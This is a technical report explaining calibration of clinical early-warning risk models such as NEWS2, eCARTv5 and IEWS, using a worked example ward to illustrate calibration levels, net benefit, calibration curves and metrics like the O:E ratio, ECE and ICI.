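# Calibration of clinical early-warning models: matching predicted risk to observed event frequency before deployment

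## Early-warning risk models and the terms needed to judge them

Hospitals use early-warning systems to find ward patients whose condition is about to get worse. Staff or software combine measurements such as breathing rate, blood pressure and blood tests into a single number, and if the number is high, a nurse, a doctor or a specialist team comes to the bedside. Many hospitals now use a statistical or machine-learning model to combine the measurements, and its output is often a probability, such as a 10% chance of dying or going to intensive care within 24 hours. Calibration is the agreement between these predicted risks and how often the predicted events occur. If a model is calibrated, about 10 in every 100 patients given a 10% risk have the event. Whether a hospital needs to check calibration before deploying a model depends on how it will use the probability, which depends on how its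 alerts work.

### From measurements to an alert

Staff can calculate England's national early-warning score by hand. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) gives each of six measurements 0 to 3 points, depending on how far it is from normal, and adds 2 points if the patient needs extra oxygen, for a maximum of 20. For example, a patient who is alert and breathing room air scores 6 if she has a breathing rate of 22 a minute (2 points), an oxygen saturation of 94% (1), a systolic blood pressure of 105 (1), a pulse of 96 (1) and a temperature of 38.4°C (1). The systematic review *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)* notes that NHS England requires acute hospitals and ambulance services to use the score.

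The total score determines what staff do next. Under the Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017), a nurse repeats the measurements at least every 12 hours at a score of 0, every 4 to 6 hours at 1 to 4, and every hour at 5 or more. At 5 or 6 the nurse also requests an urgent assessment, and at 7 or more a team with critical-care skills provides an emergency response. The patient above would get an urgent assessment. If she also needed oxygen, she would score 8 and the emergency team would see her.

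Software can run the same chain without anyone adding up points. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, studied one version at Stanford Hospital. Stanford used the Epic Deterioration Index, a model offered within the software company Epic's electronic health record. Every 15 minutes, the index uses 31 measures from the patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100. At a score of 65, the system automatically alerted the patient's nurse and physician, with instructions to meet, go through a checklist of possible causes and consider preventive steps, but it did not require any particular treatment. DIHI, Duke University's health innovation institute, runs a similar system every 20 minutes and silences further alerts about a patient for six hours after each page to avoid wearing staff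 out.

Any benefit depends on the staff who respond to the alerts. RWJBarnabas Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital group, reported that mortality among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after 11 of its hospitals began sending alerts from the same index directly to rapid response teams, the critical-care staff who treat patients on the wards. Its researchers attribute the drop to the whole program, including staff training. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the model's effect from the effects of the other changes.

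### Points and probabilities

A NEWS2 score ranks patients by risk but does not give a probability. A score of 6 indicates a higher risk than a 5 and a lower risk than a 7, but it does not mean a 6% risk. The working party that developed the original score, NEWS, reviewed the weights in earlier systems and adjusted them using clinical opinion. It then tested NEWS on 198,755 sets of observations from a UK hospital. NEWS was better than 33 other scores at identifying patients who went on to have a cardiac arrest, enter intensive care or die.

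Researchers can measure how often patients with a given score had an event afterwards. The Royal College of Physicians reports that, among 2,003 patients with sepsis in Scottish emergency departments, 11.3% of those who first scored 5 or 6 died within 30 days. That figure describes those patients, and there is no reason to expect it to hold for people who score 6 while recovering from a knee operation.

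The risk model eCARTv5, described in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025), estimates the probability that a patient will die on the ward or move to intensive care. It uses 97 inputs, including age, vital signs, laboratory results, nurses' assessments and recent trends. Its method, gradient-boosted trees, is a form of machine learning that adds together many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the ones before. The developers rescale the probability to a score from 0 to 100 for display, which is easy to misread as a percentage risk. When they tested the model at new hospitals, an event followed within 24 hours in only 14.2% of cases with a score of 97 or more.

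Machine-learning models do not always output probabilities, however. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (2026), from the hospital trust in Wigan, England, describes a regression model that produces a unitless score, with alert levels at 50 and 80. Like NEWS2, it ranks patients without estimating a probability for each one. Such a score cannot be calibrated until someone converts it into a probability.

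A probability also needs a defined event, which is the outcome the model predicts, and a time window, which is the period within which the event must happen. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores at Yale New Haven Health using a common definition: death on a ward, or direct transfer from a ward to intensive care, within 24 hours of the score. The index at Stanford also counts calls to the rapid response team. Another version of eCART, which *Comparison of early warning scores for predicting clinical deterioration and infection* tests on maternity patients, gives a probability for the next eight hours only. A patient with a steady 4% risk in every eight-hour stretch has a risk of about 11.5% over 24 hours, so an alarm set at 10% would sound for her under the 24-hour window but not the eight-hour one.

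The event rate can be the share of predictions followed by the event or the share of patients who have it, so readers need to know which one an author means. At Yale New Haven, 4.6% of admissions included an event, but the alert figures Edelson and colleagues report imply that only about 1.1% of individual scores were followed by one within 24 hours, since most scores in a hospital stay fall on uneventful days.

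### The example ward

An invented ward makes the remaining terms easier to follow, and the later arithmetic uses it too. It has 10,000 patient-days (a patient-day is one patient in hospital for one day), with one prediction for each. On 200 of them, or 2%, the patient deteriorates within 24 hours. This is roughly twice the rate per score at Yale New Haven, so the patients are rather sick, but the round numbers are easier to work with. The patient-days fall into four groups, and the true risk in each is given, although a real hospital would not know it.

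| Group | Patient-days | True risk | Events | No event | Alert at a 10% threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8,000 | 0.5% | 40 | 7,960 | No |
| Moderate | 1,500 | 4% | 60 | 1,440 | No |
| High | 400 | 15% | 60 | 340 | Yes |
| Very high | 100 | 40% | 40 | 60 | Yes |
| All | 10,000 | 2% | 200 | 9,800 | 500 alerts |

The threshold is the predicted risk at or above which the system raises an alert, here 10%. If every predicted risk equals the true one, the system alerts on the high and very high groups, 500 times in all. An event follows 100 of these alerts, which are true alerts, and the other 400 are false alerts. A false alert can still be justified, because a patient at 15% risk deserves a visit even though no event will follow 85 times in 100. But false alerts take up staff time and reduce trust. The Wigan paper gives the example of a patient whose breathing is always fast, who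 can set off NEWS2 repeatedly without getting worse, and warns that staff who see many such alerts begin to discount them.

Sensitivity is the share of events that the alerts catch, here 100 of 200, or 50%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are true, here 100 of 500, or 20%. Machine-learning papers call these recall and precision. Both are often lower in real systems. At its threshold of 97, eCARTv5 had a sensitivity of 38.6% and a positive predictive value of 14.2%. In Wigan, a NEWS2 threshold of 7 or more had a sensitivity of 38% and a positive predictive value of 16%, though that study had its own rules for counting a hit.

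Moving the threshold trades sensitivity against positive predictive value. With a threshold of 3%, the example ward would get 1,500 more alerts and catch 60 more events. Sensitivity would rise to 80%, and positive predictive value would fall to 8%. The Royal College of Physicians faced a similar trade-off with its rule that one extreme measurement should count as much as a total score of 5. An analysis of a large dataset found that escalating care on that basis would add 40% to the workload but only 3% to the bad outcomes detected, and the college downgraded the rule.

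Half the events on the example ward happen to patients whose true risk was 0.5% or 4%. A model that gives correct probabilities would not flag these patients at this threshold. To catch them without issuing too many alerts, the hospital would need a model with better information.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that the alert threshold should follow from the harm of a missed event and the harm of a needless intervention. On their reasoning, a hospital that sets the threshold at 10% accepts up to nine false alerts for each true one. The example ward has only four false alerts for each true one, because every patient above the threshold is some way above it. This reasoning requires a real probability, so it cannot produce a NEWS2 threshold of 7. If patients given a predicted risk of 10% actually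 have a risk of 20%, the hospital is applying a different trade-off from the one it chose.

Statisticians mostly measure and correct calibration on the scale of log-odds. For a risk *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A risk of 10% has odds of 1/9, or 0.11, and log-odds of −2.20; a risk of 50% has log-odds of 0. Adding a fixed amount to the log-odds multiplies the odds by a fixed factor and keeps the risk between 0 and 100%. For example, adding 0.69 doubles the odds, which raises a risk of 0.5% to 1.0% and a risk of 40% to 57%.

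### Ranking patients, and testing on new ones

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who have the event above those who do not. It is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient-day with an event has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen one without, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On the example ward, the day with the event has the higher predicted risk in 73% of pairs and the two days tie in 22%, so the AUROC is 0.84. That is close to the 0.834 that Churpek and colleagues found for eCARTv5 across 1.8 million past admissions.

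The AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted risks, so dividing every risk by 100 leaves it unchanged, as Van Calster and colleagues point out. On the example ward, no patient would then come close to the threshold. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe two real heart-disease models with AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776. At the same 20% threshold, the first selected 110 men in every 1,000 and the second selected 206, because the second model's predicted risks were too high.

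These measures mean little on the patients used to train the model, so developers test it on others. Internal validation uses patients from the same population, as when a hospital sets aside a random fifth of its admissions before building the model. External validation uses patients from another place or time. Churpek and colleagues trained eCARTv5 at seven hospitals in Illinois and tested it at 21 in Florida, Wisconsin, Connecticut and Rhode Island. The Wigan team used a single hospital, training on admissions up to July 2024 and testing first on the next three months. The share of patients with an event was 6.2% in the training period and 1.9% in those three months. Part of the drop may be due to the definition of an event, which included unplanned surgery in the training data but not in the test data. A model whose predictions still averaged 6.2% would have predicted about three events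 for every one that occurred, though its AUROC could have stayed the same.

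## What it means for predicted risk to match observed frequency

A hospital could require that 10 in every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the event. It could instead require only that predictions be right on average across the whole ward, or, more strictly, that they be right for every kind of patient. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016), in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, sorted these requirements into four increasingly strict levels: mean, weak, moderate and strong calibration. A model that meets one level also meets every level below it.

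### The four levels

In these formulas, *Y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, *p* is the predicted risk, and *x* is the patient's full set of inputs, such as age, pulse and blood results.

| Level | What must be right | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average prediction | average of *p* = P(*Y* = 1) |
| Weak | The average and the spread of the predictions | *a* = 0 and *b* = 1 in: log-odds of *Y* = 1 equals *a* + *b* × log-odds of *p* |
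| Moderate | The event frequency at each predicted risk | P(*Y* = 1, given *p* = *r*) = *r*, for every *r* the model predicts |
| Strong | The event frequency for each combination of inputs | P(*Y* = 1, given *x*) = *p*(*x*), for every *x* |

The example ward has 200 events in 10,000 patient-days, so any model whose predictions average 2% has mean calibration there. Suppose a model gives the low group a risk of 0.1%, the moderate group 2%, the high group 20% and the very high group 82%. Its predictions add up to exactly 200 events, the number that occur. But only 40 of the 100 patient-days given a risk of 82% have an event.

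A check for weak calibration would catch this error. It fits a straight line, with intercept *a* and slope *b*, that relates the log-odds of the event to the log-odds of the predicted risk. For this model the slope is about 0.6, well below 1, because its predictions are too extreme at both ends.

The calibration intercept and slope cannot describe every error. Van Calster and colleagues simulated 10,000 patients whose risk depended on the logarithm of a biomarker, then fitted a logistic regression that used the biomarker without the logarithm. The intercept was 0 and the slope was 1, because standard logistic regression always produces those values on its own training data. But a flexible calibration curve for the same patients showed that the predicted risks did not match the observed frequencies.

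In this report, "calibration" means moderate calibration, as it does for most people, unless another level is named. Strong calibration requires predicted risk to match observed frequency for each combination of the model's inputs. A model with no measure of frailty can therefore be strongly calibrated even if frail patients do worse than others with identical inputs.

Real data never satisfy these equations exactly, so researchers have to choose how much error to allow. For mean calibration, the simulation study *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) allows the average prediction to be off by 1 percentage point, or by 0.3 points when the event rate is only 3%. On the example ward, a model with an average prediction of 1.1% would fall within the 1-point margin, even though it predicts 110 events where 200 occur.

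### Calibration without ranking, and ranking without calibration

A model that gives every patient on the example ward a risk of 2% is moderately calibrated, because 2% of the patients with that predicted risk have the event. But it is useless, because its AUROC is 0.5 and its predictions never reach the 10% threshold for raising an alert.

Another model could rank the four groups correctly but predict risks 20 times too low, at 0.025%, 0.2%, 0.75% and 2%. Its AUROC would still be 0.84, but its predictions would add up to 10 events where 200 occur, and it too would never raise an alert.

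A nurse on the ward could not tell these two models apart, but only the one whose predictions are too low is worth repairing. If the hospital multiplies those predictions by 20, or lowers the threshold to 0.5%, it gets the same 500 alerts as the correct model would give. Neither adjustment helps with the other model, because it gives every patient the same predicted risk.

### Why moderate calibration keeps decisions from being harmful on average

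Van Calster and colleagues proved that decisions based on a moderately calibrated model are not harmful on average. They use "harmful" in a narrow sense that depends on net benefit, which credits a model for true alerts and subtracts a penalty for false ones:

net benefit = (true alerts − false alerts × *t*/(1 − *t*)) / *n*

Here *t* is the threshold and *n* is the number of predictions. At a threshold of 10%, *t*/(1 − *t*) is 1/9, so nine false alerts cancel out one true alert. With correct risks, the example ward has 100 true alerts and 400 false ones, for a net benefit of 0.0056, equivalent to 56 true alerts and no false ones per 10,000 patient-days. Alerting on nobody has a net benefit of 0, and alerting on everybody has one of −0.089. A model is harmful if it does worse than either of these policies, since the hospital would be better off ignoring it.

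Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, gives a short version of the proof. It starts by rewriting net benefit:

net benefit = *s*/(1 − *t*) × (positive predictive value − *t*)

where *s* is the share of predictions that lead to an alert. Net benefit is therefore positive exactly when the positive predictive value is above the threshold. On the example ward it is 20%, against a threshold of 10%.

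Under moderate calibration, the event occurs in 12% of patients with a predicted risk of 12%, in 30% of those with a predicted risk of 30%, and likewise at every other predicted risk. Everyone who sets off an alert has a predicted risk at or above the alert threshold *t*, so the event frequency in this group is at least *t*, and using the model is at least as good as alerting on nobody. It is also at least as good as alerting on everybody, because the remaining patients have an event frequency below *t* and the hospital would gain nothing by alerting on them too.

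Mean and weak calibration do not provide this guarantee, but the guarantee is modest. The model that gives everyone a 2% risk satisfies it but has a net benefit of zero. The proof does not compare the model with NEWS2 or a nurse's judgement, which are the real alternatives in most hospitals. It also concerns expected results, so a model can still do badly by chance in a particular set of patients.

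Hoessly shows with a small example that a model can also avoid harm without being moderately calibrated. On the example ward, a model could predict a 25% risk for the very high group when the true risk is 40%. The model would not be moderately calibrated, but its alerts at the 10% threshold would stay the same. If a hospital uses a model only to raise alerts at one threshold, only errors that put patients on the wrong side of that threshold matter.

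### When one predicted risk covers two kinds of patient

Moderate calibration can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 15% for 400 patient-days, but the true risk is 5% for 200 of them and 25% for the other 200. The two groups have 10 and 50 events, for a total of 60, or 15% of 400, so the model is still moderately calibrated. But if the hospital's alert threshold is 10%, the model alerts on all 400 patient-days, including the 200 with a true risk of 5%.

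These 200 unjustified alerts catch 10 events and produce 190 false alarms. At this threshold, 190 false alarms cancel the benefit of 21 true alerts, so the 200 alerts cause a net loss equivalent to 11 true alerts. A model that separated the two halves would be worth 67 true alerts per 10,000 patient-days instead of 56. The calibrated model makes the wrong decision for 200 of the 400 patient-days, although it is not harmful in the sense of the proof. Van Calster and colleagues note in their 2024 guidance that machine-learning researchers call the gap between moderate and strong calibration "grouping loss".

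A strongly calibrated model would not have this problem, but Van Calster and colleagues called strong calibration utopian in the 2016 paper. The model would need exactly the right mathematical form, which is unknown and may not exist. It would have to capture every nonlinear effect and every interaction between inputs, which is unrealistic when some inputs, such as pulse, are continuous. Even if each coefficient is unbiased, the predictions tend to be too extreme for new patients. Measurements also contain errors, which may differ between hospitals.

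Their simulations used four inputs with three possible values each, which makes 81 combinations, and gave the model the correct formula from the start. With 10,000 patients to fit the model and another 10,000 to test it, the observed frequencies for individual combinations still did not match the predictions. They matched almost perfectly with 10 million patients for each step. eCARTv5 has 97 inputs, which would make more than 10^29 combinations even if each input could take only two values.

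Van Calster and colleagues also argue that aiming for strong calibration can be counterproductive, because it encourages complex models that fit the quirks of their training data. They recommend moderate calibration instead. This seems like the right target for developers, although it can mean accepting a lower net benefit. In one of their simulations, recalibrating a poor model to the moderate level stopped it from being harmful, but the strongly calibrated model still had a higher net benefit.

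### Calibration within patient groups

Hospitals can check for part of this hidden error by testing calibration separately in groups of patients. For a group *g*, such as patients over 80, the condition is P(*Y* = 1, given *p* = *r* and group *g*) = *r*. This condition is stricter than moderate calibration and much less strict than strong calibration. The group can be defined by a variable that the model does not use as an input.

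In an example from Hoessly, a model predicts a risk of 80% for 10 men whose true risk is 40% and 40 women whose true risk is 90%. It predicts 20% for 40 men whose true risk is 10% and 10 women whose true risk is 60%. Overall, 80% of the patients with a predicted risk of 80% have the event, as do 20% of those with a predicted risk of 20%, so the model is moderately calibrated. But with a threshold of 50%, both groups would be better off if the model flagged all of the women and none of the men.

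*Development and external validation of the International Early Warning Score* (Candel, Nissen and colleagues, 2023) examined risk predictions based on NEWS, which does not account for age. The study used the records of 95,553 adults at three Dutch emergency departments, 2.4% of whom died in hospital, then tested its results on 14,809 patients at two Danish departments, where 2.5% died. In both countries, the predictions were too high for patients aged 65 or under and too low for older patients.

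To correct this, the researchers refitted the weights of the NEWS measurements and added age and sex. The new score, the International Early Warning Score (IEWS), gives men one extra point. It adds no points for patients aged 40 or under, then adds more in steps as age increases, reaching 7 for patients over 90. The Danish results below use the calibration intercept, which is above 0 when predicted risks are too low and below 0 when they are too high.

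| Age group (Denmark) | Intercept, NEWS | Intercept, IEWS | AUROC, NEWS | AUROC, IEWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–65 | −1.05 | −0.52 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 66–80 | 0.43 | −0.04 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Over 80 | 0.94 | −0.25 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| All | 0.20 | −0.21 | 0.82 | 0.87 |

An intercept of 0.94 for patients over 80 means that their odds of death were about 2.6 times the predicted odds. At a predicted risk of 5%, the actual risk would be about 12% for a patient over 80 and about 2% for a patient aged 18 to 65. The intercept for all patients together was only 0.20, which looks like mild under-prediction even though the model made large errors in opposite directions for these two age groups.

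The row for patients over 80 shows that the new score ranked them no better than NEWS did, but its predicted risks were only slightly too high, whereas those from NEWS were much too low. The AUROC does not reflect this improvement. Candel and colleagues note that NEWS left out age because including it raised the AUROC only slightly, and that calibration had not been assessed.

The correction is incomplete, since IEWS still overestimated risk for younger Danish patients. About 90% of the Dutch records also lacked a consciousness value, which the researchers had to impute. Still, in the Dutch data, the gain over NEWS at a 5% threshold was equivalent to identifying another 15% of deaths with no more false alerts.

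Checks like this need a lot of data. Van Calster and colleagues recommend at least 200 events and 200 non-events for a flexible calibration curve. The Danish data included 365 deaths, so at most one of the three age groups could have met that standard. If a hospital also divides its patients by sex, ward and diagnosis, it soon has groups with only a few events.

*Is this model reliable for everyone?* (2023) proposes testing whether any badly calibrated group exists, without having to identify it, by training further models to predict the original model's errors. If they succeed, some group of patients is getting the wrong risks. The paper recommends trying several types of model. It finds that random forests, which combine many decision trees, are poor at finding the errors of a model that is itself built from trees, as eCARTv5 is.

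### Which frequency to compare with

All of these levels compare a prediction with an observed frequency, which a hospital can count in several ways. Suppose the 10,000 patient-days on the example ward come from 2,000 stays of five days, with no more than one event per stay. The event rate is then 2% per patient-day but 10% per stay. A correct model of 24-hour risk predicts 2% on average. Someone who compared that average with the rate per stay would wrongly conclude that the model's predictions were five times too low.

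Frequent predictions complicate the count further. If software makes a prediction every 15 minutes, up to 96 predictions can fall in the 24 hours before a single event. A patient who stays for three weeks also contributes far more predictions than one who goes home the next day. The frequency per prediction is still the right comparison for a clinician who sees a 10% risk and wants to know how often an event follows. But thousands of predictions may come from a few dozen patients, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent predictions would.

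Predicted risk and observed frequency must also cover the same time window. Candel and colleagues predicted death at any point before discharge, and the median time to death was four days, so their predictions are not 24-hour risks. They acknowledge that a horizon of only a few days is usually recommended for early-warning scores, and chose theirs partly to compare their results with earlier studies.

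Models define the event differently, and a model calibrated for one definition can be badly miscalibrated for another. The model tested in *Prospective, multicenter validation of the deep learning-based cardiac arrest risk management system* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2023) predicts cardiac arrest or unplanned transfer to intensive care. *MultiCardioNet* describes another model that counts a patient as deteriorating at a score of 2 or more on qSOFA, a three-point bedside check of breathing, blood pressure and consciousness that doctors use when they suspect sepsis. Unlike a qSOFA score, transfers depend partly on whether intensive care has a free bed. Sepsis models face the same difficulty because diagnosis codes and test results identify different patients.

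Even "cardiac arrest" can be defined in different ways. *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours* tests an intensive care model and counts deaths without attempted resuscitation as arrests. These deaths made up most of the events in its external test, and staff probably expected many of them. If a doctor reads the predicted risk as the chance of an arrest that the team will try to reverse, it will seem far too high. Treatment also lowers the count, since events that staff prevent never appear in the records.

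Observed frequency depends on the population in which it is measured. In *Prediction of in-hospital cardiac arrest on general wards using calibrated machine learning*, Yu, Pan and Chen (2026) trained and tested models on 115 patients in a Taiwanese hospital who had a cardiac arrest and 115 who did not, matched by age and ward. They recalibrated the models to fit the observed frequencies in the matched data. Because the researchers selected patients so that half had an arrest, a model calibrated to this data must predict an average risk of about 50%, regardless of how common arrests are on the wards. Developers create the same mismatch when they artificially balance events and non-events in their training data.

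Arrests are much rarer on real wards than in the matched data. The trial protocol *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* cites a range of 1.2 to 10 per 1,000 adult admissions. At 5 per 1,000, the odds of an arrest are about 200 times lower than in the matched data. A predicted risk of 50% would then correspond to a real risk of about 0.5%, and 10% to about 0.06%. These conversions are approximate because the matching also removed differences in risk between ages and between wards.

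The change in population affects the alerts similarly. The best of the models detected about 95% of arrests while clearing 45% to 50% of the patients who did not have one. Roughly two in three alerts would be true in the matched data, compared with about one in a hundred if the model made one prediction per admission and there were 5 arrests per 1,000 admissions.

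## How to read a calibration curve

A calibration curve, often called a reliability diagram in machine-learning papers, is the natural way to check moderate calibration. It plots predicted risk on the horizontal axis and observed event frequency on the vertical axis. If the model is calibrated, the curve follows the diagonal.

### Building the curve

To draw the simplest calibration curve, an analyst sorts the predictions from lowest to highest, divides them into ten equal groups and plots one point for each group, with average predicted risk on the horizontal axis and observed event frequency on the vertical axis. On the example ward, each group would have 1,000 patient-days. If the model predicted every risk correctly, the first eight points would be at 0.5%, because low-risk patient-days make up 80% of the ward's total. The ninth would be at 4%. The last group would combine 500 moderate-risk,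 400 high-risk and 100 very-high-risk patient-days, and its point would be at 12%.

All ten points are on the diagonal, but they provide little evidence that predictions are accurate near the 10% alert threshold. That threshold falls inside the last group, which mixes patients at 4% risk with patients at 40%. Overestimates and underestimates within the group could cancel out, leaving its point on the diagonal. Van Calster and colleagues make the same criticism in their guidance and add that the plot's appearance depends on how the analyst defines the groups.

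A smoother estimates the event frequency at each predicted risk from patients with similar predictions, without dividing patients into groups. Loess, a common smoother, fits a small regression around each predicted risk and gives the most weight to patients with the closest predictions. Restricted cubic splines instead join several cubic curves smoothly and keep the two ends straight. CalibrationCurves, a package for the statistics software R, can draw either one. It can also draw a logistic calibration curve, which is a straight line on the log-odds scale, so its height and slope can vary but it cannot follow a local rise or dip.

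A smoothed curve needs a confidence band, because it can be far off by chance where there are few patients or few events. In a simulated example from the package's documentation, the loess curve is at 5% where the predicted risk is 0.6%, which looks like severe under-prediction. But the 95% band there runs from 0 to 18%, so the data are also compatible with a correct prediction. On the example ward, 40 events in 100 patient-days at very high predicted risk give a 95% interval of about 31% to 50%. That interval is too narrow if several of the patient-days belong to one patient, so an analyst should resample whole patients when calculating the band.

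A histogram of the predicted risks, usually along the bottom of the plot, shows how many predictions each part of the curve is based on. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) draw separate histograms for patients who had the event and those who did not. On the example ward, 95% of correct predictions would be at 4% or below. The other 5% would lie between 15% and 40%, a range that takes up six times as much of the plot's width.

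### The main shapes

Each row of this table describes a different faulty model for the example ward. All five rank the groups correctly, so each has an AUROC of 0.84, the same as a model with correct risks.

| Shape of curve | Low (true risk 0.5%) | Moderate (4%) | High (15%) | Very high (40%) | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly above the diagonal | 0.17% | 1.4% | 5.6% | 18% | 1.10 | 1.0 |
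| Wholly below the diagonal | 1.5% | 11% | 35% | 67% | −1.10 | 1.0 |
| Too extreme | 0.1% | 2% | 20% | 82% | 0 | 0.6 |
| Too close together | 1% | 4% | 10% | 20% | 0 | 1.5 |
| Crossing several times | 0.5% | 5.6% | 8% | 44% | 0 | 1.0 |

A calibration curve plots predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency of events on the vertical axis. If the curve is wholly above the diagonal, the model under-predicts risk, since events are more frequent than predicted at every level of risk. If it is wholly below, the model over-predicts. These are easy to confuse because a high curve can look like a sign of high predictions.

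Predictions that are too extreme, like those of the model in the earlier weak calibration example, give a curve flatter than the diagonal. The curve starts above the diagonal because the lowest predictions are too low, and ends below it because the highest are too high. The usual cause is overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training data and then makes predictions that are too extreme for new patients. Predictions that are too close together give a steeper curve that starts below the diagonal and ends above it. The CalibrationCurves documentation links this shape to underfitting and describes it as less common.

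A model can also have more than one calibration fault. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) describe a model for obstructive coronary artery disease that was developed at 18 European and American centers and tested on data from Innsbruck, Austria. In the test data, it overestimated risk on average (intercept −1.04) and its predictions were too extreme (slope 0.63). It overestimated risk even though the disease was more common in the test data (44%) than in the development data (31%), a difference that might be expected to cause underestimation.

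The curve for the last model in the table crosses the diagonal several times. Its predictions are slightly too high for the moderate group, much too low for the high group and slightly too high again for the very high group. If a hospital uses the model for an alarm, the error in the high group matters most, because it puts 400 patient-days with a true risk of 15% below the 10% threshold.

### Why rare events crowd the corner

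Most published curves have axes from 0 to 100%. Suppose someone draws such a plot, 10 centimeters wide, for the under-predicting model in the table. The low, moderate and high groups, which make up 99% of patient-days, all fall within the first 6 millimeters, and the alert threshold is 1 centimeter from the left edge. The rest of the plot contains only the point for the very high group, which draws the reader's attention.

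The easiest remedy is to shorten the axes. If both end at 20%, the vertical gap between prediction and outcome for the high group grows from 9 millimeters to almost 5 centimeters. *A local outpatient practice-level prediction model for short-term psychiatric emergency presentation* describes a model for a rare event and assesses the 0 to 3% region of its curve separately. Shortened axes cut off the patients at highest risk (here the very high group, whose event frequency is 40%), so it makes sense to print the full plot as well.

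The alternative is to plot both axes on a log-odds scale, which spreads out small risks. The under-predicting model gives every patient a third of the true odds, so its points form a line parallel to the diagonal and 1.10 above it (the natural logarithm of 3). On ordinary axes, the same error appears as four different gaps, from 0.3 to 22 percentage points. Spread errors are also easier to see on the log-odds scale, where they tilt the line.

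The log-odds scale gives very small risks too much space. It puts 0.01% and 0.03% as far apart as 10% and 25%, although no ward would treat a patient at 0.01% differently from one at 0.03%. It also cannot show a group with no events, because the log-odds of zero is minus infinity. Shortened axes are probably better for clinical staff, who think in percentages, and the log-odds version is useful to whoever has to fix the model.

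### The formulas

Several numbers usually accompany the curve. In the formulas below, *y* is 1 for an event and 0 otherwise, *p* is the predicted risk, *L* is the log-odds of *p*, and *N* is the number of predictions.

O:E ratio = Σ*y* / Σ*p*

calibration intercept = *α* in: log-odds of the event = *α* + *L*

calibration slope = *b* in: log-odds of the event = *a* + *b* × *L*

The O:E ratio is the number of events that occurred divided by the number the model predicted. A ratio above 1 means the model under-predicted. To get the calibration intercept, an analyst fits a logistic regression with the predicted log-odds as an offset, which means their coefficient is fixed at 1 and the regression can only shift the predictions up or down. If the intercept is positive, *e* raised to the intercept is the factor by which the predicted odds are too low. The calibration slope is the coefficient of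 the predicted log-odds in a separate regression that estimates this coefficient instead of fixing it.

That second regression also has an intercept, *a*, which often causes confusion. It is the log-odds of the event for a patient whose predicted risk is 50%, and few patients on a ward have a risk near that. The "too extreme" model in the table predicts the right number of events, so its calibration intercept, *α*, estimated with the slope fixed at 1, is 0. Its *a* is about −1.0, which can be mistaken for strong over-prediction. *Prediction of vancomycin-resistant phenotype in ICU-onset sterile-site Enterococcus-positive cultures* reports both numbers, but calls *a* the "calibration intercept" and *α* "calibration-in-the-large". In this report, the calibration intercept is always *α*.

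Two other measures summarize the distance between the curve and the diagonal:

expected calibration error (ECE) = Σ *w* × |*m* − *f*|, summed over groups

integrated calibration index (ICI) = (1/*N*) × Σ |*p* − *o*|, summed over predictions

For each group, *w* is its share of all predictions, *m* is its average predicted risk and *f* is its event frequency. In the ICI, *o* is the height of the smoothed curve at *p*. Both measures are average errors in probability, but the ICI uses the smoothed curve instead of groups. *Graphical calibration curves and the integrated calibration index (ICI)* adds E50 and E90, the median and 90th percentile of the errors that the ICI averages.

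Both measures ignore the sign of an error, so they cannot distinguish under-prediction from over-prediction. They also depend on the analyst's choices. The standard ECE uses groups of equal width, such as 0 to 10% and 10% to 20%, and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out that some of these groups may contain few patients or none. The review also notes that the same model's ECE falls as the test data grow, so comparing a small hospital's ECE with a large one's is unfair.

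Chatterjee and Barber (2026) note in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* that nobody can estimate the true expected calibration error (ECE) with guaranteed accuracy without assumptions about the data. They propose an alternative that compares patients with neighboring predicted risks, and find that it tracks the true ECE better than the grouped versions.

### The ovarian-tumor case

The guidance from Van Calster and colleagues, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025), applies 32 performance measures to one model, ADNEX, which estimates before surgery the chance that an ovarian tumor is malignant. Its developers used data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. The test data came from 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, of whom 434 (49%) had a malignant tumor.

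| Measure | Value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.91 | 0.89 to 0.93 |
| O:E ratio | 1.23 | 1.17 to 1.29 |
| Calibration intercept | 0.81 | 0.62 to 1.01 |
| Calibration slope | 0.93 | 0.83 to 1.05 |
| ECE | 0.091 | 0.072 to 0.117 |
| ICI | 0.094 | 0.074 to 0.118 |

The model ranks the women very well but underestimates their risk of cancer. An O:E ratio of 1.23 means that it predicted about 353 malignant tumors and there were 434. The intercept of 0.81 means that the odds of cancer were about 2.2 times the predicted odds, so a woman with a predicted risk of 10% had a real risk of roughly 20%. The spread of the predictions was about right, since the interval for the slope includes 1.

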